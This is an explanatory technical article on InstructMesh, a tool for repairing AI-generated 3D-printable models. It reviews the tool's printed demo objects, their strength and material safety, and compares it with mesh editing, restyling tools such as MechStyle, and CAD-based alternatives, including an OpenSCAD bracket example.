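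For the repairs, the more important difference is how the printers support overhanging parts. The J55 prints supports in a separate material that dissolves afterwards. A home printer usually builds them from the same plastic as the object, and the user breaks them off by hand. Removing them is easy under a dragon's wing but may be impossible inside a whistle's air chamber or an octopus's leg. A home user might have to turn the model on its side or reshape the channel so that it needs no support.

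Objects that hold liquid can leak when printed at home, even if the mesh is watertight, because small gaps may remain between the lines of plastic. A successful print on the J55 therefore doesn't guarantee that the same file will work on a home printer.

The J55 prints far more accurately than InstructMesh can edit. According to Stratasys, 95 percent of rigid models under 100 millimetres come out within 0.18 millimetres of the intended size. One voxel on the 10-centimetre mug is almost nine times as wide as that margin, so if a part from the J55 doesn't fit, the coarse edit is a more likely cause than the printer.

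### The six printed objects

Three of the six printed objects reportedly work. The whistle sounds, the robot moves, and the dispenser pours. The team also calls its mug, brace and glasses functional, but doesn't describe anyone using them.

The dragon mug needed the simplest repair, since the team only had to remove its lid. In Shipps's description, the dragon seems to wrap around the mug and its tail forms the handle. With an open top and an unbroken wall, the mug should hold cold water, but hot coffee could soften it, because rigid PolyJet resins generally start to soften at around 50 degrees Celsius.

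The octopus dispenser took far more work. The team opened the top, made a tunnel through each leg, and thickened the area around the opening, which comes to about ten edits if the model has eight legs. Shipps reports that liquid flows out of each leg and can fill several cups at once.

Whether the cups fill evenly is a harder test, and the team gives no measurements. For slow flow through a narrow tube, the flow rate is

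Q = π r⁴ Δp / (8 μ L)

Here r is the tube's radius, L is its length, Δp is the pressure difference between its ends, and μ is the liquid's viscosity. Because flow varies with the fourth power of the radius, a tunnel four voxels wide would carry about 3.2 times as much liquid as one three voxels wide. In a short, wide tunnel, the flow depends more on the area of the opening, so the ratio would be about 1.8. A one-voxel difference between two legs could therefore leave one cup half empty when another is full.

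The seashell whistle is the most convincing of the six, because a whistle with the wrong shape inside makes no sound. The player's breath has to pass through a narrow channel and strike an edge, where the stream of air flips rapidly from side to side. The chamber behind the edge then resonates. The team added the missing chambers by making tunnels and adjusting the resonating space. They report that the print produces a clear tone.

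A simple whistle's pitch is roughly that of an air-filled bottle:

f = (c / 2π) √(A / (V L))

In this formula, c is the speed of sound, A is the area of the opening, V is the volume of the chamber, and L is the effective length of the opening's neck. A chamber 10 percent too large lowers the pitch by only about 5 percent, or a little less than a semitone, so the coarse voxel grid is good enough for the chamber of a toy whistle, though not for a whistle that has to play in tune. The channel and the edge have to line up more precisely. The team doesn't say how many versions it printed before one worked.

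The team generated the model for the shrimp-shaped robot with the prompt "colorful shrimp with several legs". The robot is a bristle bot, whose legs lean slightly so that they slip more easily in one direction than in the other, and each shake from the motor pushes the body slightly forward. The team shortened the opposing legs, hollowed out the belly for the electronics, and added a tunnel for the motor.

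Faruqi and colleagues report that the printed shell lets the robot walk in a set direction, and Shipps describes the robot sliding across surfaces like a wind-up toy. Neither says how fast or how straight it goes. Still, any forward movement is evidence that the leg repair worked, since the original legs should have kept the robot in place.

The brace and the glasses are weaker evidence. The team prompted for "a knee brace in the style of blue denim jeans" and then cut holes for the straps. Shipps says the brace was made to match a patient's jeans, but Faruqi and colleagues mention no patient. The strap holes don't affect how the brace fits the leg or how much it lets the knee bend, which determine whether it works.

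The team corrected the lenses, bridge and arms of the butterfly glasses. They should now stay on someone's face if they are the right width. Since InstructMesh can't make hinges, the arms presumably don't fold.

The experts who built InstructMesh made all six objects. The tool is meant to help novices repair models they can print and use, but nobody has reported printing and using one that a novice repaired. The team also doesn't say how many other objects it tried, so its success rate is unknown.

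### Strength and fit

Faruqi and colleagues present the six objects as examples of what the tool can make, and say these examples do not replace systematic tests of printability. The researchers do not report testing how much load any of the objects can bear.

The thin bridge on the glasses shows why a look at the model isn't enough. For a simple bar held at one end and loaded at the other, the greatest stress is

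σ = 6 F L / (b h²)

F is the force, L is the bar's length, b is its width, and h is its thickness in the direction of the force. Thickening the bar from one voxel to two cuts the stress to a quarter. A reviewer can see that the bridge is thicker and mark the repair as successful. But whether the bridge survives someone sitting on the glasses depends on the force and the strength of the plastic, and InstructMesh has neither number. The same is true of the dragon's tail, which has to carry the weight of a full mug.

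According to NEWSru.co.il, InstructMesh doesn't yet replace an engineering check, but its developers hope to add strength calculations and simulated loads. Faruqi led an earlier project, MechStyle, which restyles existing 3D models and simulates how the changes affect their strength. MIT News reports that MechStyle can stop the restyling once the stress reaches a set threshold, or make smaller changes near the parts at risk. It can't improve a model that wasn't viable to begin with.

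PhysiOpt, another tool from CSAIL, makes small changes to a generated object to make it structurally sound. The user types in what the object is for. MIT News describes one example, a printed drinking glass with a flamingo's leg for a handle and base. A similar calculation after an InstructMesh repair could test the dragon's tail before printing.

The team doesn't report any measurements of fit either. The shrimp's motor evidently went into its cavity, but a small motor can sit loosely and still shake the shell. Strap holes can also be slightly off and still work. A lid that has to close tightly or a case that has to grip a phone would have been a better test.

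### Contact with food and skin

Five of the six objects touch the body or hold drinks. Faruqi and colleagues don't name the resins they used or discuss whether those resins are safe for these uses.

The University of Washington's *Objet 30 Resins SOP* (2024), a safety sheet for similar resins, describes fully cured prints as safe to handle without gloves, but requires gloves for removing a print from the machine because the print may still have uncured resin on it. Residue would be harder to clean from the whistle's chamber or the octopus's legs than from the outside of a mug.

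Putting a print in your mouth is also different from handling it. Stratasys' *VeroContactClear* describes a transparent resin for prototypes that touch skin or go in the mouth, and lists it for a related printer, the J55 Prime. The resin isn't on the J55's 2020 materials list. Shipps describes the whistle as shiny blue, so it can't be made of that resin alone.

Stratasys rates its biocompatible PolyJet resins for 30 days or more of contact with skin and up to 24 hours with mucous membranes, such as the lining of the mouth. Those ratings would cover wearing a knee brace and briefly testing a whistle, but they don't show whether a resin is safe for storing drinks, where chemicals could pass into the liquid. Until someone checks the materials, the mug and the dispenser are best treated as demonstrations.

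A home user would face a different version of this problem, with other plastics and additives. InstructMesh doesn't cause the problem, since it only changes shapes, but turning an ornament into a usable mug gives people a reason to drink from it.

### Printability and comparisons with other methods

To test printability systematically, the team could start with the models it already has. The novices' 60 sessions should have produced 60 repaired models, and running them all through a slicer would show how many have gaps, walls too thin to print or loose pieces. The team could then print a random sample on an ordinary home printer and have people use the objects. This would test the 140 successful repairs in a way that an expert can't by looking at meshes.

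The researchers also didn't compare InstructMesh with writing a new prompt or repairing the mesh by hand, and they list both comparisons as future work. They argue that rewording a prompt is unreliable, citing earlier research in which non-experts wrote prompts that were too vague or too rigid. This research is a good reason to expect InstructMesh to do better than rewording a prompt, but it can't show by how much.

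Generating new models may be a stronger competitor than it sounds. At 31.7 seconds per model, the study's ten-minute limit leaves time for 18 new attempts. If each has an independent chance p of being free of flaws, the chance of getting at least one good model is

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁸

Even if only one model in 20 comes out right, this is about 60 percent, and for one in ten it is about 85 percent. The calculation leaves out the time needed to inspect each new model. The user would also probably lose the original dragon, though losing the original may not matter for a plain mug.

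Novices would be slower at first if they repaired models by hand, though the difference might shrink with practice. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would give separate groups of novices the same flawed models and the same amount of time. One group would use InstructMesh, one would write new prompts, and one would use a modelling program after a short lesson. The researchers would then print every result and count how many objects work and how many still look like what the user asked for.

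## When to use another method

The best way to get a working object depends mainly on what the user starts with and which part of the result has to be right. InstructMesh suits someone who has just generated a model, likes most of it and can point to the flaw. But it repairs only models it has generated, and nobody outside the team can download it yet. The team also hasn't tested it against any alternative, so a comparison has to rely on separate tests of each method.

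### Generating the whole model again

Rewording the prompt regenerates the whole object, and Faruqi and colleagues cite research in which users kept fixing one problem only to lose a detail they liked.

Editing a picture gives more control than rewording a sentence. The user takes an image of the flawed model, changes one part of it in an image editor, and generates a new model from the result. Ton, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free 3D Editing via Feature-Divergence Localization and Trajectory Correction*, compared this approach with five methods that edit the existing model. They used the 300 edits in Edit3D-Bench, the test set that Li and colleagues built for VoxHammer, and measured how far the surface had moved in places that should have stayed the same. Their measure was the Chamfer distance, which in its usual form is

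CD(A, B) = mean_a min_b ‖a − b‖ + mean_b min_a ‖b − a‖

Here a and b are points sampled from the old surface A and the new surface B. The formula computes the average distance from each surface's points to the nearest point on the other surface, then adds the two averages.

The distance was 0.0466 for complete regeneration and between 0.0311 and 0.0394 for the five editing methods, so regeneration changed the rest of the object about 20 to 50 percent more. The difference was modest, but the generator had a lot to copy because the edited pictures matched the originals outside the edited area. A reworded text prompt would probably preserve less of the object.

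Regenerating a model is better than repairing it when nothing in it is worth keeping. For example, someone who wants a plain mug can prompt the generator with a picture taken from slightly above, so that the mug's opening is visible. Regenerating also makes sense when a model has many flaws, because the time spent on separate repairs adds up.

### Repairing the mesh by hand

Modelling programs work on a mesh from any source and can cut to an exact size. To cut open the dragon mug in Blender, the user places a cylinder inside it, enters the cylinder's diameter and height, and subtracts it from the mug. This removes the lid and, if the mug is solid, also creates the cavity. The dragon's triangles stay where they are unless the cylinder touches them.

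The difficulty is learning Blender. Kohout argues that its editing tools are fairly easy to learn but hidden among features for animation, video editing and physics simulation. According to Kohout's guide, a beginner can start editing in under five minutes, not counting installation. But the guide promotes a Prusa course, and its example is a vase with a deliberately simple mesh. Generated models are often much more complex, which can slow down the computer and make parts harder to select.

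Blender is free and available now, so it suits anyone who expects to repair more than a few models. It is better than InstructMesh for downloaded files and for holes that need a particular diameter. InstructMesh should be easier for a first repair, especially on a curved part where no simple cylinder or box fits.

Automatic repair programs are useful for gaps and stray triangles, but they can undo a functional repair. *MeshRepair* (2026) describes how an older program, MeshFix, makes a mesh watertight by filling every loop of bare edges, including openings that the designer left on purpose. If a mug's wall is a single sheet, the rim is a bare edge and MeshFix closes the top. It leaves the mug open if the wall has inner and outer surfaces that meet at the rim, because then there is no bare edge.

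*MeshRepair* describes a more selective model that takes the whole mesh as input and predicts which triangles to delete or add. The user doesn't have to paint a region, which helps when a mesh has many small defects. Like other mesh-repair software, the model doesn't check whether a mug is open.

### Regenerating one part

A third group of tools lets a generator redesign part of a model. Meshy released a commercial tool of this kind, Meshy Edit, on 16 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Meshy Introduces Prompt Editing for Selected Parts of 3D Models*, the user draws around an area with a lasso, refines the boundary with a brush and types an instruction, and can add up to five reference images. An edit takes about a minute and costs 20 credits. Meshy saves the result as a separate model and keeps the original.

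This method is close to InstructMesh's workflow, except that the generator determines what the new part looks like. It suits changes that are hard to build from InstructMesh's six operations, but a user who tries to open a closed mug might get another lid.

Meshy Edit changes shape but not colour, and accepts only high-polygon models made with Meshy 6 or 7.1. The company says the tool preserves everything outside the selection, but EconoTimes gives no measurements. It is the obvious first choice for someone who already uses Meshy, as long as they compare the old and new models before printing.

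Researchers have developed several ways to protect the rest of the object. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CraftMesh*, keep most of the original mesh and replace only what needs to change. Their program works in four steps:

1. It renders a picture of the model, and the user edits the picture.
2. An image-to-3D generator produces a new mesh from the edited picture.
3. The program cuts out the edited part and adds it to the original mesh, or subtracts it if the user wants to remove something.
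4. It smooths the join by gradually blending the directions in which the two surfaces face.

CraftMesh suits additions where the new part needs plenty of detail and the old parts must not change, such as the team's example of adding wings to a deer. During its last step, only points within a set distance of the join can move, so the rest of the original mesh stays fixed. InstructMesh can't guarantee this because its decoder rebuilds the whole surface after each edit. CraftMesh can also start from a mesh made elsewhere.

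VoxHammer, which regenerates a region and restores TRELLIS's saved features everywhere else, did well in its developers' tests. *VecSet-Edit* (Hsiao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from testing its own editor against several of the same methods on the same test set. The table shows both teams' Chamfer distances (lower is better) for the parts that should have stayed the same.

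| Editor | Li and colleagues | Hsiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VoxHammer | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| TRELLIS's own method | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| Instant3DiT | 0.016 | 0.124 |
| MVEdit | 0.017 | 0.188 |
| VecSet-Edit | Not tested | 0.011 |

Each team's own editor came first in that team's test. VoxHammer and TRELLIS's method swapped places between the two tests, and MVEdit's error was 11 times as large in the second. A different distance formula can't easily explain this, because it wouldn't raise one method's error elevenfold while lowering another's. The teams may have aligned the old and new meshes differently. If an edited model is slightly shifted or rescaled, every point on it counts as having moved. Small differences between these editors mean little until someone independent repeats the tests.

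Hsiao and colleagues also found that converting a mesh into their generator's format and back, without any edit, produced an error of 0.006, more than half of VecSet-Edit's total. InstructMesh avoids this error because it edits TRELLIS's own grid and needs no conversion.

A low error can also mean that an editor has done too little. A stripped-down version of VecSet-Edit had an error of only 0.006, but its results matched the requested picture less well than the full version's, with a similarity score of 0.79 against 0.92. People's judgements are a useful check. When twelve 3D practitioners each compared results for ten edits, VecSet-Edit got 59 percent of the votes for preserving the rest of the model and VoxHammer got 22 percent.

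VecSet-Edit also shows that an editor doesn't need a voxel grid. Its generator, TripoSG, stores a shape as an unordered set of feature vectors. Hsiao and colleagues decoded only the vectors that started out inside a chosen box. The result was within a Chamfer distance of 0.05 of the real part in 69 percent of cases, and within 0.01 in 44 percent. The vectors therefore keep a rough location, though it is much less exact than a voxel's.

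Better tests are becoming available. *3DMorph* introduces Delta3D, a test set that includes the correct edited mesh for each example, so researchers can check the new part as well as the old ones. But all these tests compare shapes on a computer, so they may not reveal that a whistle with a perfectly preserved shell has a chamber that makes no sound.

### Restyling a model that already works

A user can start with a working object and change its appearance, instead of generating a beautiful object and repairing its function. Faruqi and Mueller's group at MIT built three tools for this before InstructMesh. These tools suit common objects, because model-sharing sites already have plenty of working mugs, hooks and phone stands.

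The first, Style2Fab, protects the parts that make an object work. MIT News' *AI-driven tool makes it easy to personalize 3D-printable models* explains that it divides a model into segments by how its surface curves and bends. It then compares each segment with those of 294 models that the researchers labelled by hand, and labels a segment functional if it closely matches functional ones. The user can correct the labels before typing a style, and the program then changes the shape and colour of only the decorative segments.

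The user has to check the labels because the same shape can have different uses. Faruqi gives the example of a vase, which might stand on a table, where the base matters, or hang from the ceiling on a string, where whatever holds the string matters.

With Style2Fab, someone could cover the outside of an open mug with dragon scales and keep the mug open by marking the rim and the inside as functional. But Style2Fab reshapes an existing surface, so it is a poor way to make a handle in the form of a whole dragon. InstructMesh is better when the unusual shape is the main reason for making the object.

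TactStyle is for objects that should feel a certain way. The user supplies a picture of a texture, such as wood or stone, and a generative model converts it into a heightfield, a map of how far each point should rise or sink. The program applies these heights to the 3D model's surface and uses Style2Fab's method for the colours. MIT News' *3D modeling you can feel* reports an experiment in which people judged the generated textures to feel similar to the originals, but gives no figures. InstructMesh can't do this because its voxels are larger than the bumps in many textures.

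### MechStyle and the strength of restyled objects

The third tool, MechStyle, deals with strength. A new texture can weaken an object even if its functional parts keep their shape, because it can thin a wall or add weight in the wrong place. In *MechStyle*, Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) first measured how often this happens by restyling 30 popular Thingiverse models, all strong enough before restyling, in six ways each, including "brick", "cactus" and "crochet".

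The researchers then simulated dropping each of the 180 results onto a hard surface. They used finite element analysis, which divides an object into thousands of small blocks and calculates the stress in each. They assumed the objects were made of PLA, a common plastic for home printers that starts to deform permanently at a stress of about 45.6 megapascals, and counted a model as broken if the stress went above this anywhere.

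Only 46 of the 180 models, about 26 percent, survived. The result depended on the style and the object. A pen holder reached four times the limit in the brick style but survived in the "green" style, which barely changed its shape. A phone stand with thicker parts survived in the brick style.

MechStyle puts the simulation into the restyling process. The style generator works in 200 small steps, and in each step it moves every point on the surface slightly in or out. MechStyle multiplies each movement by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask:

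d′ = m × d

Here d is the movement that the style calls for, m is the mask, and d′ is the movement that MechStyle allows. The mask depends on s, the stress at that point divided by a critical value. The team set the critical value at a fifth of the stress at which the plastic starts to deform, or about 9.1 megapascals for PLA. They tried two formulas that reduce movement gradually:

m = 1 − s (linear)

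m = e^(−s / (1 − s)) (exponential)

| Stress as a share of the critical value | Movement allowed, linear | Movement allowed, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 80% | 20% | 2% |

The exponential version allows almost as much styling where stress is low but almost none where stress is high. A third version lets each point move freely until its stress reaches the highest level found anywhere in the original model, then freezes it.

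Time was the main obstacle to simulating after every styling step, which would have taken about 15.5 hours per model. One styling step took 2.67 seconds on average, but one simulation took 4.61 minutes. The team tried several schedules that simulate less often. One runs a new simulation when a point has moved by more than 10 percent of the local thickness. Another lowers that threshold where the stress is already high, so a small change to the thin bridge of a pair of glasses triggers a simulation sooner than the same change to a thick base.

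The researchers tested every combination of three masks and four schedules on all 180 pairs of model and style, for a total of 2,160 runs. The share of models that survived rose from 26 percent to between 80.2 and 100 percent, depending on the combination, and three combinations reached 100 percent. The best two overall used the stress-based schedule with either the exponential or the freezing mask, and were also among the fastest. The researchers found no significant loss of style, judging by how well pictures of the results matched the prompt.

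These strength results are much better than any reported for InstructMesh, but they come from a simulation. MechStyle used the same kind of simulation to guide the restyling and to test the result, so any error in it would affect both. Faruqi and colleagues assume that simulated stress predicts how a printed object behaves, and they acknowledge that the printing method and slicer settings also affect strength. Home printers build objects in layers, and the bond between layers is usually weaker than the plastic.

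InstructMesh's drop test differs from everyday use. The team chose a 1.5-metre fall because it needs no information about the object's purpose, and novices may not know what forces to enter. It is a reasonable test for glasses or a pillbox, but less so for a wall hook, which rarely falls and may have to carry a coat for months.

MechStyle could still be useful after an InstructMesh repair. It runs as a Blender plug-in and can show a model's stress as a heat map, with weak areas in red. If the thickened bridge of the butterfly glasses appeared in red, the user could thicken it again.

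### Why exact parts need CAD

CAD is the better choice when the object has to fit something else. A mesh stores a screw hole as a ring of triangles, with no record that it is a hole or how wide it should be. A CAD program stores it as a circle with a diameter and a position. To change the hole from 4.2 to 4.5 millimetres, the user types the new number and the program rebuilds the part.

Dimensions can also depend on each other. The diameter of a lid that fits into a jar can be

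d_lid = d_opening − 2c

where c is the gap on each side. If the lid sticks, the user increases c by a tenth of a millimetre and prints it again. If the jar gets wider, the lid follows. In a mesh, the two parts are unrelated lists of points, and someone has to change both by hand.

Threads are even harder for InstructMesh. A standard M5 screw, which is 5 millimetres thick, advances 0.8 millimetres per turn. On an object 100 millimetres tall, one voxel covers almost two full turns of that thread, so no edit to the grid could create the thread. Many CAD programs can add a standard thread from a menu.

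Organic shapes suit meshes better than CAD. A dragon's wing doesn't need to be accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, and building it from sketches, extrusions and cuts would take a very long series of steps. A mesh just lists the points on the wing's surface, however irregular they are. For an object that needs both precise parts and organic shapes, such as a screw-top jar with a dragon on it, the user can make the jar and lid in CAD, generate the dragon separately and join the meshes before printing.

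### Turning a mesh into an editable part

A user who has only a mesh of a mechanical part can try to convert it to CAD. MIT MechE's *AI-guided optimization tool makes product design faster and more accessible* says that rebuilding such a part by hand can take hours or even days. It describes CADFit, a program by Nehme, Whalen and Ahmed that recovers a series of design operations from the shape.

CADFit works by repeatedly fitting whatever is left over. As *CADFit* (2026) describes the procedure, it first builds a rough CAD solid S from the mesh M, then calculates two differences:

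R⁺ = M \ S

R⁻ = S \ M

R⁺ is material missing from the solid, and R⁻ is material the solid shouldn't have. The program reconstructs each as a separate shape, then adds R⁺ to the solid and cuts R⁻ away. It repeats this until both volumes are below a set tolerance or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose the mesh is an L-shaped bracket with two screw holes. The first attempt might produce the L without the holes. R⁻ then consists of two small cylinders, and cutting them out completes the part.

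A tolerance based on volume can miss small but important errors. If the bracket is 120 millimetres long, 20 millimetres wide and 4 millimetres thick, with one arm 40 millimetres high, its volume is about 12,500 cubic millimetres. Making both holes 4.2 millimetres wide instead of 4.5 changes the volume by only 16 cubic millimetres, or 0.13 percent. The user should therefore check the important dimensions after a conversion. Correcting them is easy because each hole now has an editable diameter.

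CADFit can also start from a photograph if an image-to-3D generator first turns the photograph into a mesh, so it could be a next step for a generated object that turns out to need exact dimensions. The code is public, and it can run without sending a company's designs to the cloud.

Mesh2Cad, a free Python program by Emir Mrkaljevic, is an alternative for simpler parts. August (2026), in *Mesh2Cad Automates Re-Modelling*, recommends it for boxes and brackets with holes, rounded edges and chamfers, and says it doesn't work for organic shapes. The program produces a CAD file only if the part matches the mesh within a tolerance. August expects it to save "a couple minutes", far less than the hours or days in MIT's description, but a simple bracket doesn't take long to redraw.

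### Generating CAD from a picture or a sentence

AI models can also write a CAD program without making a mesh first. Given a picture of a part, a vision-language model writes the operations that build it. The usual problem is that the program fails to run or produces the wrong shape, especially for complicated parts.

*GIFT* (Giannone, Doris and colleagues, 2026) improves such a model by training it on its own attempts. The system runs the model's programs and compares the resulting shapes with the correct ones. It keeps accurate programs even if they use different steps from the original, since there are many ways to build the same bracket. It also turns near misses into new training examples, which teach the model to handle parts that are difficult for it.

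Without this training, one way to get a good result is to generate many programs and keep the best. GIFT gives similar benefits with 80 percent less computing when the model is in use, because more of the model's early attempts are good. GIFT is meant for engineers with an existing design. Ahmed, who worked on both GIFT and CADFit, told Zewe (2026), in *A better way to turn 2D designs into 3D models*, that current models often produce shapes too simple for practical use.

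Many household repairs need only a simple part, such as a bracket, where the blocky look of GPT-6 Astra's swordsman wouldn't matter. A general-purpose LLM can write a short script for such a part in OpenSCAD, a free CAD program that builds models from code. An LLM agent can also run the script, look at a picture of the result and correct its mistakes.

The text also makes errors easier to find. If an LLM gets the distance between two holes wrong, the user can see the number and change it.

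### Choosing for three objects

For a decorative mug with a dragon handle, the dragon makes the object worth printing, and the opening doesn't have to be exact. InstructMesh would suit this repair, which takes one painted region and one instruction, but it isn't available. For now, someone with a Meshy model can try Meshy Edit, and anyone else can use Blender. If the body of the mug is a solid cylinder 80 millimetres wide and 100 millimetres tall, subtracting a cylinder 72 millimetres wide and 90 millimetres deep leaves a 4-millimetre wall, a 10-millimetre base and room for about 370 millilitres. Regenerating the whole mug makes sense only if the user doesn't mind getting a different dragon.

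A bracket with two screw holes should come from CAD. Suppose it is 120 millimetres long and has to fit two 4-millimetre screws that are 80 millimetres apart. In InstructMesh, each voxel would be about 1.9 millimetres wide. A hole two voxels wide would be too small for the screw, and a hole three voxels wide would leave 1.6 millimetres of play. The user would also have to paint the holes in the right places by eye. The bracket might work, but the OpenSCAD version is both exact and short:

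```
difference() {
  union() {
    cube([120, 20, 4]);
    cube([4, 20, 40]);
  }
  translate([20, 10, -1])
    cylinder(h = 6, d = 4.5, $fn = 64);
  translate([100, 10, -1])
    cylinder(h = 6, d = 4.5, $fn = 64);
}
```

The two cubes form the L, and the program subtracts two cylinders to make the holes. All lengths are in millimetres, and `$fn` sets how many sides approximate each circle. The holes are 20 and 100 millimetres from one end, so they are 80 millimetres apart. If the screws are too tight, the user changes 4.5 to 4.7. Someone who already has a mesh of the bracket can try Mesh2Cad first, then CADFit if the part is more complicated.

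A load-bearing hook needs a calculation before it needs a style. Suppose the arm is 15 millimetres wide and carries a 5-kilogram bag, or about 50 newtons, 30 millimetres from the wall. The same bar formula as for the bridge of the butterfly glasses gives a greatest stress of

σ = 6 × 50 × 30 / (15 h²) = 600 / h²

where h is the arm's thickness in millimetres and the result is in megapascals. An arm 4 millimetres thick reaches 37.5 megapascals, which is uncomfortably close to the 45.6 at which PLA starts to deform. At 9 millimetres, the stress is only 7.4, which leaves room for a sharp tug and for imperfections in the print.

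For a decorated wall hook, the user can draw a plain hook in CAD or download one that other people have printed and used. MechStyle is well suited to decorating it. MIT News' *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use* describes a wall hook restyled as a cactus that can hold mugs, coats and backpacks. MechStyle's drop test doesn't represent the load of a hanging bag, so the user should check that the hook's arm is still about 9 millimetres thick after restyling.

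The hook should lie on its side in the printer, so that the layers run along the arm and the load doesn't pull them apart. PLA can slowly bend under a constant load that it carries easily at first, so the user can test the hook with twice the intended weight for a few days before hanging anything fragile on it.
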